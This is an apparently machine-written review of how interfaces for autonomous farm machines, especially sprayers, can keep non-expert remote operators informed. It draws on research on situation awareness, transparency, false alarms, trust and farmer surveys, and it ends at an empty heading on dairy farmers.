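# Showing non-expert operators what autonomous farm machines are doing

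## Autonomous farm machines, their operators and the data they collect

An autonomous farm machine does farm work using its own sensing and decisions, without a person steering it. Examples include driverless tractors, sprayers, weeding robots, milking robots and crop-spraying drones. Nearly all of them still depend on an operator, who sets the job, handles what the machine cannot and is responsible for the result. Panfilov and Mann (2018) call this "supervised autonomy".

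On a conventional tractor, the operator picks up much of what matters without trying, through the windscreen, the seat and the sound of the engine. In *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Edet and Mann (2020) observed a sprayer driver at work and found that the driver looked at nine areas, spending 39% of the time on the view ahead. An operator outside the cab loses all of this and has only the interface, meaning the screen, sounds, vibrations and controls through which operator and machine exchange information. Many of these operators are neither engineers nor confident computer users, and what the interface should show them is still an open question.

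### The machines

*Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, describes four designs for driverless tractors. Some makers keep the cab so that a person can still drive. Others remove the cab but let the tractor pull ordinary implements, so the farmer doesn't have to buy new ones. DOT combines the tractor and implement in a single unit, which gives engineers more freedom, but the farmer can't use existing implements with it. Fendt's Xaver project replaces the large tractor with a swarm of very small machines.

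Farmers can also make an existing tractor driverless with a retrofit kit. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Quint Pottinger planted 2,000 acres in Kentucky with a retrofitted tractor. He wakes its computer by text message at about 5:30 in the morning, checks the cameras and presses go by six, and the tractor plants until around midnight. Sabanto's retrofit system gained support for planting in November (*Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities*, High Plains Journal, 2026), and *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes an Agco kit for working the soil. There are fewer purpose-built machines. One is the AgXeed AgBot T2, which the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson leased, according to *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (FarmingUK, 2026).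 The industry report covered in that article forecasts that hybrids, which the farmer drives to the field before handing over control, will come first. Kubota's orchard tractor for spraying and mowing is still in a pilot programme (*Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*, Martin, 2026).

A sprayer carries a tank, a pump and a boom, the long horizontal arm that holds the nozzles. Weeding robots, some of which also spray, use cameras to tell crop from weed and then kill the weed with a guided hoe, a tiny dose of herbicide or a laser, methods listed in UK-RAS Network's *Agricultural Robotics* (2018). *Food's future* (Nleya, Ndlovu and Velempini, 2026) cites a 95% reduction in herbicide use for the Solix robot in Brazil. Some of these tools ride behind a driverless tractor. Verdant Robotics' SharpShooter, which aims at single plants, now works with Sabanto's tractors, according to Evertiq's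 *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026).

Milking robots were already common in 2018, although only a small share of herds used them. They stay in one place in a barn and the cows come to them, so the operator mostly needs to know about individual cows and the milking equipment. A spray drone, by contrast, moves fast, and someone has to keep refilling and recharging it because it has a small payload and a short flying time.

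### One sprayer, from sensor to screen

Students at the University of Manitoba built an autonomous sprayer for the 2019 agBOT Challenge, a contest that Purdue University sponsored. They converted an all-terrain vehicle to steer itself and fitted it with a plot sprayer, a small sprayer that researchers use on trial plots. As it drove through a cornfield, the machine had to distinguish corn from weeds and apply fertiliser to the corn and herbicide to the weeds.

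The machine carried four cameras and a set of sensors for navigation and spraying. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, explains how such sensors work on another Manitoba sprayer, which a lawn tractor pulled and which only imitated an autonomous machine:

- An ultrasonic sensor on top of each tank measures the distance down to the liquid. The longer the distance, the emptier the tank.
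- The same type of sensor, near the middle of the boom and pointing at the ground, gives the boom's height.
- A flow meter between the pump and the boom measures all the liquid on its way to the nozzles.
- An electric valve at each nozzle opens or shuts it.

An autonomous tractor usually gets its position from satellite navigation, which can be accurate to within centimetres when it uses a correction signal known as RTK. The tractor's speed is calculated from its change in position or measured by a sensor on the wheels.

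Some of the numbers on an operator's screen are calculations. The application rate, the amount of liquid per area of field, is one:

rate (litres per hectare) = 600 × flow (litres per minute) ÷ [speed (km/h) × boom width (metres)]

A sprayer with a 3-metre boom that travels at 6 km/h and releases 6 litres a minute covers 300 square metres a minute and applies 200 litres per hectare. If it slows to 3 km/h and the flow stays the same, the dose doubles, even though the tank, pump and nozzles are all working properly. A single flow meter can detect a drop in flow, but it cannot show which nozzle has clogged.

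The students' machine made its decisions on board. One computer processed the images and distinguished corn from weeds, while others read the remaining sensors and controlled the steering and valves. The computers also sent sensor data over the internet to a web server that supplied the operator's screen, so in principle a person could supervise from anywhere with a connection.

The screen Mann and colleagues describe has a toolbar at the top with a start button, an emergency stop and a notification bar, where short texts appear beside a green, yellow or red status light. Below the toolbar are three live videos, one showing the view ahead and one the view along each side of the boom. The bottom part holds the indicators, which are gauges, icons and numbers that each show one measured value: vehicle speed, engine speed, tank levels, application rate or boom height. A drawing of the boom moves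 up and down with the real one, and each of its six nozzles appears as a green triangle when active or a red square when blocked. The screen also shows the weather and a map of the ground already covered.

This screen does not show video from the fourth camera, which finds the weeds, and the published layout does not show which plants the software classified as weeds. An operator can see that a nozzle is working, but can only judge whether it is spraying the right plant by looking closely at the boom video.

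Even information that reaches the screen may arrive late. A Manitoba team mounted a small computer on a riding mower and sent video over distances of 200 to 600 metres, by mobile network and by direct radio, at four sites. The delay mostly stayed below 300 milliseconds, during which a sprayer travelling at 6 km/h moves half a metre. At one site with poor mobile coverage, it reached 86 seconds, enough time for the same sprayer to move more than 140 metres from the position shown on screen. The industry report covered by FarmingUK calls for machines that process information on board and keep working safely when the connection drops.

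### Where the operator watches from

Remote supervision means watching over a machine, and stopping or redirecting it, without sitting on it. From interviews with designers, Edet and Mann (2020), in *Remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, drew up four places from which a farmer might do this. Mann and colleagues weigh them as follows:

- In the field, the operator drives another machine and keeps the interface in its cab. Help is close, but when the autonomous machine breaks down both machines may stand idle.
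- At the edge of the field, the operator drives nothing and is free to bring supplies, make repairs and answer alerts.
- In the farm office, the operator can get on with other work, at the price of a slower response when something goes wrong outside.
- Away from the farm, the operator can follow the work but hardly fix anything. Somebody else has to, perhaps a service company for a fee, and Mann and colleagues doubt that many farmers would accept this, because they like to be self-sufficient and much field work cannot wait.

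The edge of the field ranked as the most viable of four places from which to supervise a machine on large grain farms. The ranking came from a paired comparison, in which the better option of each pair scores one point and the other none. Nobody in the exercise supervised a machine from any of the four places, so the result is a reasonable guess by informed people. The designers also weakly preferred a tablet as the device.

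Farms have a financial reason to let operators supervise from outside the field. Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, point out that robots often cost more than conventional machines when the law requires a person on site all the time. They add that closer supervision can still pay where a robot needs frequent help.

An interface has to do different things depending on where the operator is. An operator at the edge of the field can look up from the tablet and see a boom dragging on the ground, but an operator in the office has only the screen. An operator driving a second tractor has to steer amid engine noise and can only glance at another display.

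### What the interface must let the operator do

Edet lists seven things an operator should be able to do through the interface. Mann and colleagues reproduce the list but do not check the students' sprayer against it, although their description of the sprayer makes this easy to do.

| The operator should be able to | On the students' sprayer |
|---|---|
| Start the work | Start button |
| Monitor the machine's measurements | Speed, tank level, application rate, boom height, nozzle state |
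| See key parts of the machine in real time | Three live videos |
| Locate the machine in the field | Coverage map |
| Receive notice of important events and faults | Text messages with a coloured status light |
| Ask what the machine plans to do | Nothing described |
| Stop the machine or alter its plans | Emergency stop; no way to alter a plan described |

The gaps are at the bottom of the table. Some gaps are to be expected in a student project, but their position also makes sense because a machine's plans are harder to display than a tank level. A tank level is already a number and only needs a gauge. To show plans, designers have to turn a route or a pending decision into something a person can read, and then decide what the person may change.

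### Three meanings of "low-skill"

Fendt's marketing manager, Ed Dennett, says in the industry report that "machines need to be simple and able to look after themselves". What counts as simple depends on the operator, because "low-skill operator" can mean someone who lacks experience with farm machinery, digital skills, or literacy in the language of the interface.

Operators may need different kinds of help with the same fault, such as a sprayer boom that has risen too high, letting the wind carry the spray away. A farmer with thirty years of spraying experience recognises the problem on sight, but may miss it if the warning is two menus deep in an app that has just logged them out. This farmer needs few steps, large controls and gauges like the ones in the old cab. An engineering student finds the menu at once and reads "boom height 95 cm", but does not know whether that is good or bad.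 The student needs a gauge that marks the normal range, an explanation of the consequence and a suggestion of what to do. A seasonal worker who knows both sprayers and phones but reads little English understands only the colour of the text in the notification bar. Pictures, a translation or a spoken message would help this worker, but a longer explanation in English would make things worse.

So a change that helps people who lack one kind of knowledge or skill can hinder people who lack another. Added text helps the student, but it clutters the farmer's screen and excludes the worker. Some people also lack two or three kinds of knowledge or skill at once.

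It is hard to tell how many operators fall into each group. Nleya and colleagues list gaps in technical expertise among the main barriers to farm robots, but don't divide those gaps by group. In 2018, UK-RAS Network put the average age of a British farmer at 58 and the number of migrant workers in British farms and food factories at about 65,000. These figures are weak proxies, since many farmers of that age handle a tablet well and many migrants read English. UK-RAS Network also points out that people on farms wear gloves and have wet, muddy hands, which makes fine controls impractical for experts and beginners alike.

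The distinction matters most when interpreting experiments. Nunoo's 20 participants were 18 to 35 years old, came through university networks and had no farming experience. They were new to machinery but very probably comfortable with screens. Their results may apply to a new farm employee of the same age, but are of little use for understanding an older farmer who knows machinery and is less comfortable with screens. Mann and colleagues describe a camera study that recruited both inexperienced students and practised farmers, a better design for this purpose because it can show differences between the groups.

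### Four terms

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose a sprayer has 20 litres of herbicide left in its tank and uses 4 litres a minute. Reading "20 litres" is level 1. Realising that this will not finish the field is level 2. Level 3 is foreseeing that the tank will run dry in five minutes, half a kilometre further on, and having the refill ready there. According to Mann and colleagues, the application rate on the students' screen supports only level 1, while the tank gauge with its coloured bar can support all three.

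Transparency is how well the operator can tell from the interface what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Nunoo describes a 2016 concept tractor from New Holland that could detect an obstacle but relied on the supervisor to choose a way around it. If such a tractor stops and the screen shows only a red light, transparency is low. Transparency is much higher if the screen shows that something is blocking the path, the tractor's planned route, and that it will stay stopped until the supervisor chooses a way around.

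An explanation is narrower and covers only why the machine reached one particular decision or recommendation. Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI*, treat it as a condition for trustworthy AI, and they have in mind an expert who wants to know why the software arrived at a result. Mann and colleagues describe a farming example from some two decades before that chapter. Whenever a driverless tractor detected an obstacle, it sent a picture to a remote helper, and the interface marked the part that the software had classified as the obstacle. The designers preferred a tractor that stops too often to one that fails to stop, so the helper had to sort real obstacles from false alarms. A person who sees the marked area can recognise a clump of tall weeds without knowing anything about image processing.

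The System Usability Scale (SUS), published by John Brooke in 1996, measures how usable people find a system. Users rate their agreement with ten statements, alternately favourable and critical, from 1 to 5. The standard scoring subtracts one from the rating of each favourable statement, subtracts the rating of each critical statement from five, and multiplies the sum of the results by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. For example, a farmer who rates every favourable statement about a sprayer screen 4 and every critical one 2 gives the screen a score of 75. The average score is about 68, and scores are not percentages.

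Nunoo describes a different conversion, which multiplies the mean rating by 20. This method gives the same farmer's answers a score of 80, and it gives someone neutral on every statement 60 instead of the standard 50, so Nunoo's figures are not exactly comparable with the usual benchmark. A more basic limit is that the scale measures only how easy a screen feels to use, and an operator can find a screen very easy to use while overlooking a blocked nozzle shown on it.

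## What theory says an operator must see to stay in control

An operator has to notice a reason to stop a machine before pressing the stop button. Human-factors research, the study of how people and machines work together, gives reason to doubt that someone watching an autonomous machine will notice in time. Most of this research is on pilots, soldiers and control-room staff, and its application to farming is based more on argument than on experiments.

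### Why people lose track of what they only watch

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley argues that as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less able to take over. Endsley calls this central difficulty the automation conundrum. Operators in this state are "out of the loop".

Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, names three causes of lost situation awareness. The first is that attention fades, especially when operators trust the machine. Quint Pottinger's tractor plants for about eighteen hours a day, and nobody can watch a screen closely for that long. Participants in a Manitoba sprayer simulation grew visibly bored when all they had to do was watch. The second is lost feedback, which engineers sometimes remove on purpose and sometimes by accident. Sprayer operators, for example, accidentally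 lost the sound of the pump when they no longer sat in the machine. The third is passivity. A driver has to notice a wet patch to steer around it, but someone watching the field go by on video may not notice it.

Operators of reliable machines also get little practice at intervening. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) reports that Waymo's self-driving cars covered 1.45 million miles in California in 2019 and handed control to a human 110 times, about once every 13,000 miles. At 10 km/h, a tractor with the same record would run for more than 2,000 hours between interventions. The comparison is loose because fields and roads pose different problems, but an operator who intervenes that rarely will not be good at it.

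The evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem is old and fairly solid. A U.S. Air Force report that draws on about four decades of experience and research lists it among the main challenges of automation for aircrew. None of that evidence comes from farmers, but Mann and colleagues apply the argument to farm machines. They add that passive monitoring is hard work, so a farmer who has to do it loses one of the reasons for buying the machine.

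Devitt (2021), in *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture*, describes a slower version of the same loss. Farmers learn about their land while doing other things. Someone checking an irrigation channel also sees the crop, smells the soil and compares the sky with the forecast, and months later uses these observations in another decision. If robots do these checks, the farmer's knowledge will depend on what the robots record and how the interface presents it. This seems plausible, but Devitt offers it as an argument and did not measure what farmers forget.

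Endsley recommends designing for the operator's change of role. According to Mann and colleagues, the interface should help the operator move from passive supervision to intervention when it is needed. On a farm, this means the screen has to work for someone who has not looked at it for two hours. That person needs to know where the machine is, what has happened in the meantime, what the machine will do if nobody acts, and how long there is to decide.

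Another remedy is to leave the operator some of the work. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep people involved. A sprayer that suggests where to refill and waits for the farmer's approval works at one of these intermediate levels. This takes some of the farmer's free time but keeps them informed.

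### What the machine should show about itself

Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory turned Endsley's three levels of awareness into a recipe for displays in 2014. They call it the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, where an agent is any machine or program that acts on its own sensing and decisions. The model sorts what the display should contain:

- Level 1 covers what the machine is doing: its state, its goal and its current action.
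- Level 2 covers why, meaning the reasoning and the constraints behind the action.
- Level 3 covers what the software predicts will happen next and how uncertain the prediction is.

Suppose a weeding robot skips a row. At level 1 the screen shows "Row 12 skipped". At level 2 it adds "Soil too wet for the hoe". At level 3 it adds "Return planned for 3 pm; 60% chance that the soil will be dry enough".

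Endsley's levels describe what the operator is aware of, whereas Chen's describe what the display shows, so a display can contain all three of Chen's levels while the operator takes in none of them. Chen's model is also mostly about the machine, but an operator has to follow the crop as well. Endsley's later *Supporting Human-AI Teams* addresses this by separating awareness of the task, the machine and how the operator and machine are sharing the work. For example, an operator may know that a field is half sprayed and that the sprayer is working properly, yet wrongly assume that the sprayer will refill itself.

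### One blocked nozzle at three levels

The wording of a fault message can save the operator work. For example, a sprayer with nozzles half a metre apart might develop a single fault while travelling at 12 km/h.

| Level of awareness | Message | What the operator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perceiving | "Nozzle 4 blocked" | What this does to the crop |
| 2, understanding | "A 0.5 m strip is unsprayed" | How fast the missed area is growing |
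| 3, foreseeing | "At 12 km/h you will miss 0.6 ha an hour" | Whether to stop now or respray later |

The last figure is the width of the strip times the distance covered in an hour: 0.5 m × 12,000 m = 6,000 m², or 0.6 hectares.

An experienced sprayer driver can work out the bottom row from the top one, and may find the longer messages a nuisance. Someone new to spraying probably couldn't work out the rest from "Nozzle 4 blocked". The red square on the Manitoba students' screen gives only that top-row message, so the operator has to work out the rest.

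Even the level 3 message omits things that matter, including the share of the work affected. On a 3-metre boom with six nozzles, 0.6 hectares an hour is a sixth of the work and most people would stop, but on a 36-metre boom it is 1.4% and a farmer racing the rain might reasonably carry on. The message also covers only future losses, while an operator who returns to the screen 20 minutes after the blockage needs to know which 0.2 hectares the sprayer has already missed. Finally, the sprays from neighbouring nozzles often overlap, so the strip may have received a thin dose instead of none, and an experienced driver will know that "unsprayed" is then the wrong word.

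The level 3 sentence is the most useful of the three but the hardest for a worker who reads little English. A map showing a red stripe growing behind the sprayer would convey much the same information without words.

### What the transparency experiments found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the fullest review of whether such information helps. It covers 17 experiments, published from 2000 onwards, that compared more and less transparent versions of an automated system in safety-critical work. Eight of them used Chen's model. The results depended heavily on the participants' task.

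In six experiments, people responded to proposals from software, for example by choosing between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. When the software was more transparent, they were generally better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, and their workload did not rise. Some responded faster and others slower, so the effect on speed is unclear.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found a moderate tendency towards better awareness, better performance and lower workload in five experiments where people supervised a machine and stepped in when necessary.

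In the remaining six experiments, participants only monitored, and the findings are unclear. Hardly any of these experiments measured performance, since participants had nothing to perform. This gap matters because passive monitors are the operators Endsley worries about. The results support showing more to operators who have decisions to make, but they don't show that a better screen will help operators who only monitor.

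Skraaning and Jamieson ran three of the experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. Spoken and visual feedback improved the operators' awareness when it covered both which equipment had failed and why, but not when it covered only the failure. In the third experiment, software ran the whole plant and two additional displays showed what it was doing. The displays brought no benefit, and the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the separate displays drew attention away from the process itself. A farm equivalent would be a second app that shows a sprayer's reasoning, which the operator would have to look away from the boom to read.

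Longer messages can also fail to help. In one experiment, a robot gave messages like "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Adding that the turn was meant to avoid a collision made no difference to awareness, presumably because people had already guessed the reason. People who supervised a robot in a maze reported a higher workload with more transparency, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Only one other experiment of the 17 found an increase in workload.

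None of the 17 experiments was about farming, and nine were military. Their samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve experiments used students or other laypeople, which van de Merwe and colleagues count as a weakness. For studying low-skill operators, it is partly a strength, because these participants, like Nunoo's, resemble a new farm employee more than an experienced farmer who dislikes screens. In one experiment, transparency improved awareness when the researchers quizzed participants about the situation, but not when participants rated their own awareness.

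Van de Merwe and colleagues left trust out of their review, and other studies have found mixed results. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), participants played a game with several robots under four transparency modes. Their trust in the interface differed significantly between the modes, but their ratings of their own performance did not. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people who had to engage with information about the situation made more effort but were less frustrated and felt they had done better. Seeing and using this information did not change their trust in the AI's abilities. Those who worked with the figures behind its recommendations trusted it slightly less than those who only saw them, though the difference was not statistically significant. A drop in trust is not necessarily bad, because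 it may mean that people found real weaknesses.

### Why most obstacle alerts can be false

A reliable machine will communicate with its operator mostly through alerts, and even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. In an illustrative example, not based on any real tractor, camera software judges 10,000 scenes, 5 of which contain an obstacle. It detects 99% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the scenes without one, so about 50 of its 55 alerts are false.

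| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| No obstacle | about 50 | about 9,945 | 9,995 |
| Total | about 55 | about 9,945 | 10,000 |

Of about 55 alerts, roughly 5 (9%) are real, although the detector is wrong about only one scene in 200. Obstacles are rare, so even a small error rate on the many empty scenes produces far more alerts than a high success rate on the few scenes that contain one.

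A better detection rate would barely change the operator's day. If the software caught every obstacle, 9.1% of alerts would be real instead of 9.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would leave about ten alerts, half of them real. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but engineers hesitate to do this because it would then miss more people and animals. The 99% detection rate may also be too optimistic for some conditions. *People in the weeds* (2015) tested detection software for city streets on images from an autonomous tractor. It describes reliable detection of people off-road as a key challenge, because weeds and branches get in the way and people are not always standing up. Detection software has improved a great deal since then, but tall weeds still hide obstacles.

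One answer is to have a person sort the alerts, as the "remote troubleshooter" did for an early driverless tractor. Stentz, Dima and colleagues built that tractor and report in *A System for Semi-Autonomous Tractor Operations* (2002) that it drove seven kilometres on its own when tested in a Florida orange grove. Mann and colleagues describe a later orchard system whose designers did not expect the supervisor to keep watching the video. When the tractor stopped and a warning appeared, the supervisor checked the video and decided whether to send someone to clear the path.

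The troubleshooter's job fits the research well. Instead of monitoring the machine, where the benefits of transparency are unproven, the troubleshooter answers its proposals, where the evidence for those benefits is strongest. The job also relies on telling a shadow from a ditch, which most people can do without training.

Companies have since adopted the idea. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) reports that Deere bought SparkAI, a firm that combines people and software to settle unclear scenes while the machine is working. If Deere's people settle these scenes, the farmer is interrupted less often but also sees less of what is difficult for the tractor. Sabanto leaves the decision to the operator. Its *Obstacle detection override* instructs the operator to check the video for a real object and for shadows, rain, snow, fog and overhanging branches. The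 "Yes, continue" button stays disabled until the video is running. Once the operator presses the button, the system ignores the existing detections for 60 seconds.

The weak point is that an operator who sorts through fifty false alarms may start dismissing alerts out of habit. After correctly pressing "Yes, continue" ten times in a row, the operator has every reason to expect the next alert to be false as well. Suppose the operator then dismisses the alert for one real obstacle in twenty. In the example above, this would add about 0.25 missed obstacles per 10,000 scenes to the detector's 0.05, so the operator would miss five times as many as the detector. The one-in-twenty figure is also invented, but any rate above about one in a hundred would make the operator the larger source of misses.

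### Trust that matches the machine

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the machine is at the task at hand. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that people may leave a reliable machine unused because they trust it too little, or rely on a machine where they shouldn't because they trust it too much.

The words "in the task at hand" matter because a detector's alerts can be much less reliable than its silence. In the same example, about one alert in eleven is correct, and the detector is wrong in about one of every 200,000 scenes where it raises no alert. A well-calibrated operator therefore doubts the alerts, checks each one anyway, and relaxes when there are none. A "99% accurate" label would encourage the opposite. The operator's trust also has to change with conditions, since a detector that does well on bare soil may do badly in tall weeds.

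Devitt splits trust into competence, which covers skill, reliability and experience, and integrity, which covers motives, honesty and character. A robot has no character of its own, so its integrity comes from the people who design and sell it. Farmers should forgive failures of competence more easily than failures of integrity. If a fruit-picking robot gets stuck on a fallen branch, the farmer is annoyed but clears the path before the next run and keeps using the robot. If the maker locks the farmer out of the farm's own data until the farmer pays extra, the farmer may stop trusting the robot altogether.

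Devitt puts mysterious behaviour in the second group. A robot that picks fruit in an order no grower would choose, for no visible reason, can look untrustworthy even when the order is sensible. Transparency can therefore also protect trust by showing the reason for an action. If a tractor halts for a shadow and displays a picture of it, the operator can forgive the mistake, but a red light alone invites suspicion. Devitt did not test the asymmetry on farmers. The paper is about why farmers do or don't adopt robots, so it covers winning trust more than limiting it, although an operator can trust even an honest company's robot far too much.

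Moraru, Zhivkov and colleagues (2023), in *A Variable Autonomy approach for an Automated Weeding Platform*, propose to build trust in stages. Their ARWAC robot weighs less than 250 kg and cuts blackgrass, a weed, out of cereal fields. Software plans its work from a map, made from drone photographs, of where blackgrass is likely to be growing. The user moves through three settings:

1. In "low-trust autonomy", the user writes the robot's plan, action by action, and watches how it behaves on that particular farm.
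2. In "partial-trust autonomy", the software proposes a plan. The user can challenge it by asking why the robot would do one thing and not another, and then accept or reject it.
3. In "full-trust autonomy", the robot plans and weeds a field that the user has selected, and nobody has to approve the plan.

The appeal is that users see the robot's mistakes while they are still paying attention. Moraru and colleagues define trust by how easily a user can tell where the AI succeeds and fails, which is close to calibration. They want users to stay at the first setting until they have worked a representative number of their own fields.

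This order has three problems. The first setting requires the most planning from the people who know the robot least, and an operator who is new to both farming and software might never move beyond it. The last setting takes users out of the loop just when they have stopped expecting trouble. Finally, a robot that has worked well on dry fields in April may deserve less trust on wet ones in October, but the design has no rule for moving a user back to an earlier setting. Moraru and colleagues had not yet tried the proposal on users when they published it. They planned to test the robot first, so that ordinary bugs would not determine how much people trusted it.

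### When more information is too much

The findings so far support showing the operator more, but too much information may overwhelm a novice. In *Still Not Solved*, Rea and Seo (2022) reviewed research on remotely controlled robots and found that extra sensors do not always improve awareness, because people can attend to only so much at once. They see this as one reason why non-experts still struggle with such robots. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* adds that transparency can reduce guesswork, but that overlong descriptions of a decision take effort to follow.

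Operators need more than a green light on the screen. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people make more errors when they have too little or too much to do, and perform best somewhere in between. Devitt also objects that very simple reports may not evoke the memories and mental images that farmers use to plan.

A better approach is to layer the detail, showing the operator a little at first and letting them open the rest. Rea and Seo describe a tablet interface from Clearpath Robotics that spreads its sensor data over several tabs. The operator has less to take in at once, but takes longer to reach any particular item. Layering therefore helps only if the operator sees the most important information first.

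Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* offers a way to choose what to show first. Displays support awareness best when they show what is happening now and what is coming. Explanations mostly cover what has already happened, and they help people understand how the system works. For the blocked nozzle, the top layer would show the growing stripe on the map, the missed area per hour and a suggestion to stop. One tap would bring up the reason for the warning, and another would bring up the flow readings. The reasons can wait until the sprayer is standing still, but the warning must appear immediately and not be buried in a menu, where a farmer who is uneasy with screens may miss it.

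Sabanto's help page *Warning: Obstacle* follows a similar order. It opens with what the system has detected and a warning that the vehicle may soon pause. It then describes the sensors and their three distance zones, and ends with what to do. A novice in a hurry might want to know what to do before reading about the sensors.

The best top layer will differ between operators. Farmers often ask for many readings, and an experienced one may prefer the flow rate to a sentence about its consequences. The transparency experiments cannot show which top layer is best. All 17 added information cumulatively, so participants who saw the predictions generally saw the status and the reasons as well. The experiments did not test whether a novice who sees only "you will miss 0.6 ha an hour" does as well as one who sees all three levels.

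## Surveys and interviews on what farmers want to be shown

Researchers have asked sprayer operators in western Canada and dairy farmers in Germany what an operator should see first, and have asked growers, machinery makers and crop advisers about related matters such as trust and data. Most respondents were judging machines or messages that existed only on a questionnaire, so their answers are good evidence of what farmers expect and worry about but weaker evidence of what would help them supervise a machine.

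### What sprayer operators asked for

Edet, Hawley and Mann (2018), in *Automation of Agricultural Machines*, surveyed farmers and agriculture students in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba between November 2016 and January 2017. They received 141 responses and dropped those that were incomplete or came from people without sprayer experience, which left 61. Of these, 97% were male, 72% owned a farm and 48% were 15 to 25 years old. Just over half had sprayed for five years or less.

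The researchers also asked what an interface for remotely supervising an autonomous sprayer should show. Mann and colleagues group the answers by the share of respondents who recommended each item. The respondents were very probably the same 61 people, since *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers* (Edet, 2021) describes a single survey of the farming community.

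| | At least 75% wanted it | 51–75% | 25–50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying | Boom height, nozzle status, spray pressure, application rate, area covered, travel speed, wind speed and direction | Strips missed or sprayed twice, delivery rate, current task, daily temperature | Humidity, altitude |
| Navigation | Current location, route taken, overhead view | Distance travelled | Compass |
| Warnings | Plugged nozzle, breakdown, obstacle, lost GPS signal, unexpected shutdown | Falling tank or fuel level, change of route | Task completed, strips missed or sprayed twice |

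At least 75% also wanted each of seven readings about the machine itself: engine temperature, engine speed, fuel level, oil pressure, hose leaks, whether the boom is folded, and the agitator that keeps the tank mixed. That brings the top group to 23 items. The researchers concluded that all 23 belong on the interface, but together with a video picture they would fill a tablet. With 61 respondents, the margin of error around 75% is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so support for items just above and just below the 75% cutoff may not differ.

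*Remote supervision of autonomous agricultural sprayers* (Mann, Edet and Hawley, 2018) describes a follow-up in which experienced operators rated each item on a five-point scale. The items differed in importance and in how often operators used them, which are separate reasons for giving an item space on the display. Oil pressure rarely drops but matters a great deal when it does, so it could stay hidden until it leaves its normal range. Travel speed changes all the time and affects the dose, so it should probably always be visible.

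At least 75% of respondents wanted a warning about a plugged nozzle, but no more than half wanted one about strips that the sprayer had missed or sprayed twice, even though a plugged nozzle causes that damage. This is probably because people who know sprayers can work out the damage from the fault. Edet and colleagues excluded people without sprayer experience, so the survey cannot show what beginners would choose, and beginners might well reverse the order.

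The questionnaire's list of items also shaped the result. Mann and colleagues record tank level, the planned route and the coverage map only among respondents' additional suggestions. Tank level is an important reading on a sprayer, so the questionnaire probably did not offer it. The planned route is also important because it is one of the few items that show an operator what the machine will do next. Its absence from the ranking is weak evidence about how many farmers want it.

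Of the respondents, 69% would accept an autonomous sprayer, but only 49% would be at least somewhat comfortable with one in their field. Of the 19 people who would reject it, eight wanted full control of the steering. A good interface could ease some of the others' concerns, such as not being able to see the crop, judge the spray pattern or notice drift, but not their concern about the price. Edet and colleagues calculate that resolving all the concerns other than steering control would raise acceptance to 87%, assuming that nobody would then refuse for a new reason. They also recommend a manual written for operators instead of engineers.

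Edet and colleagues report that less experienced operators, who were mostly younger, were more comfortable with complex sprayers, though the gap is very small. Of those with up to five years of experience, 78% were at least somewhat comfortable, compared with 75% of those with more. But among respondents who had autosteer, which keeps a machine on a satellite-guided line, 60% of the more experienced group found it very easy to adopt, compared with 41% of the less experienced group. This sample gives little support to the idea that older farmers cannot cope with new equipment, although farmers who dislike it may be less likely to answer a survey about it.

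### Where the designers agreed and differed

The designers whom Edet interviewed about remote supervision included university researchers, entrepreneurs and machinery industry leaders. Most rated fuel level, location, spray pressure, application rate, nozzle status and boom height as essential, as the farmers had. They also rated tank level and the coverage map as essential, which supports the suspicion that the farmers' questionnaire had left out something important.

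The designers ranked tyre pressure higher than the farmers did and added battery status, which does not appear in the farmers' results. Wind speed and direction were in the farmers' top group, but Mann and colleagues do not name them among the designers' essentials. A designer who relied only on other designers could easily miss wind, which matters for spraying.

Designers disagreed more about live video than about gauges. According to Mann and colleagues, most farmers and most designers thought the operator should have access to video. Edet and Mann describe the designers as split on the idea, though most believed it would reassure the farmer. Some farmers wanted several camera views because a single one would not show the whole operation. Video can reassure someone without helping them find a fault, and experiments have since compared it with gauges for fault-finding.

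### How much explanation dairy farmers wanted

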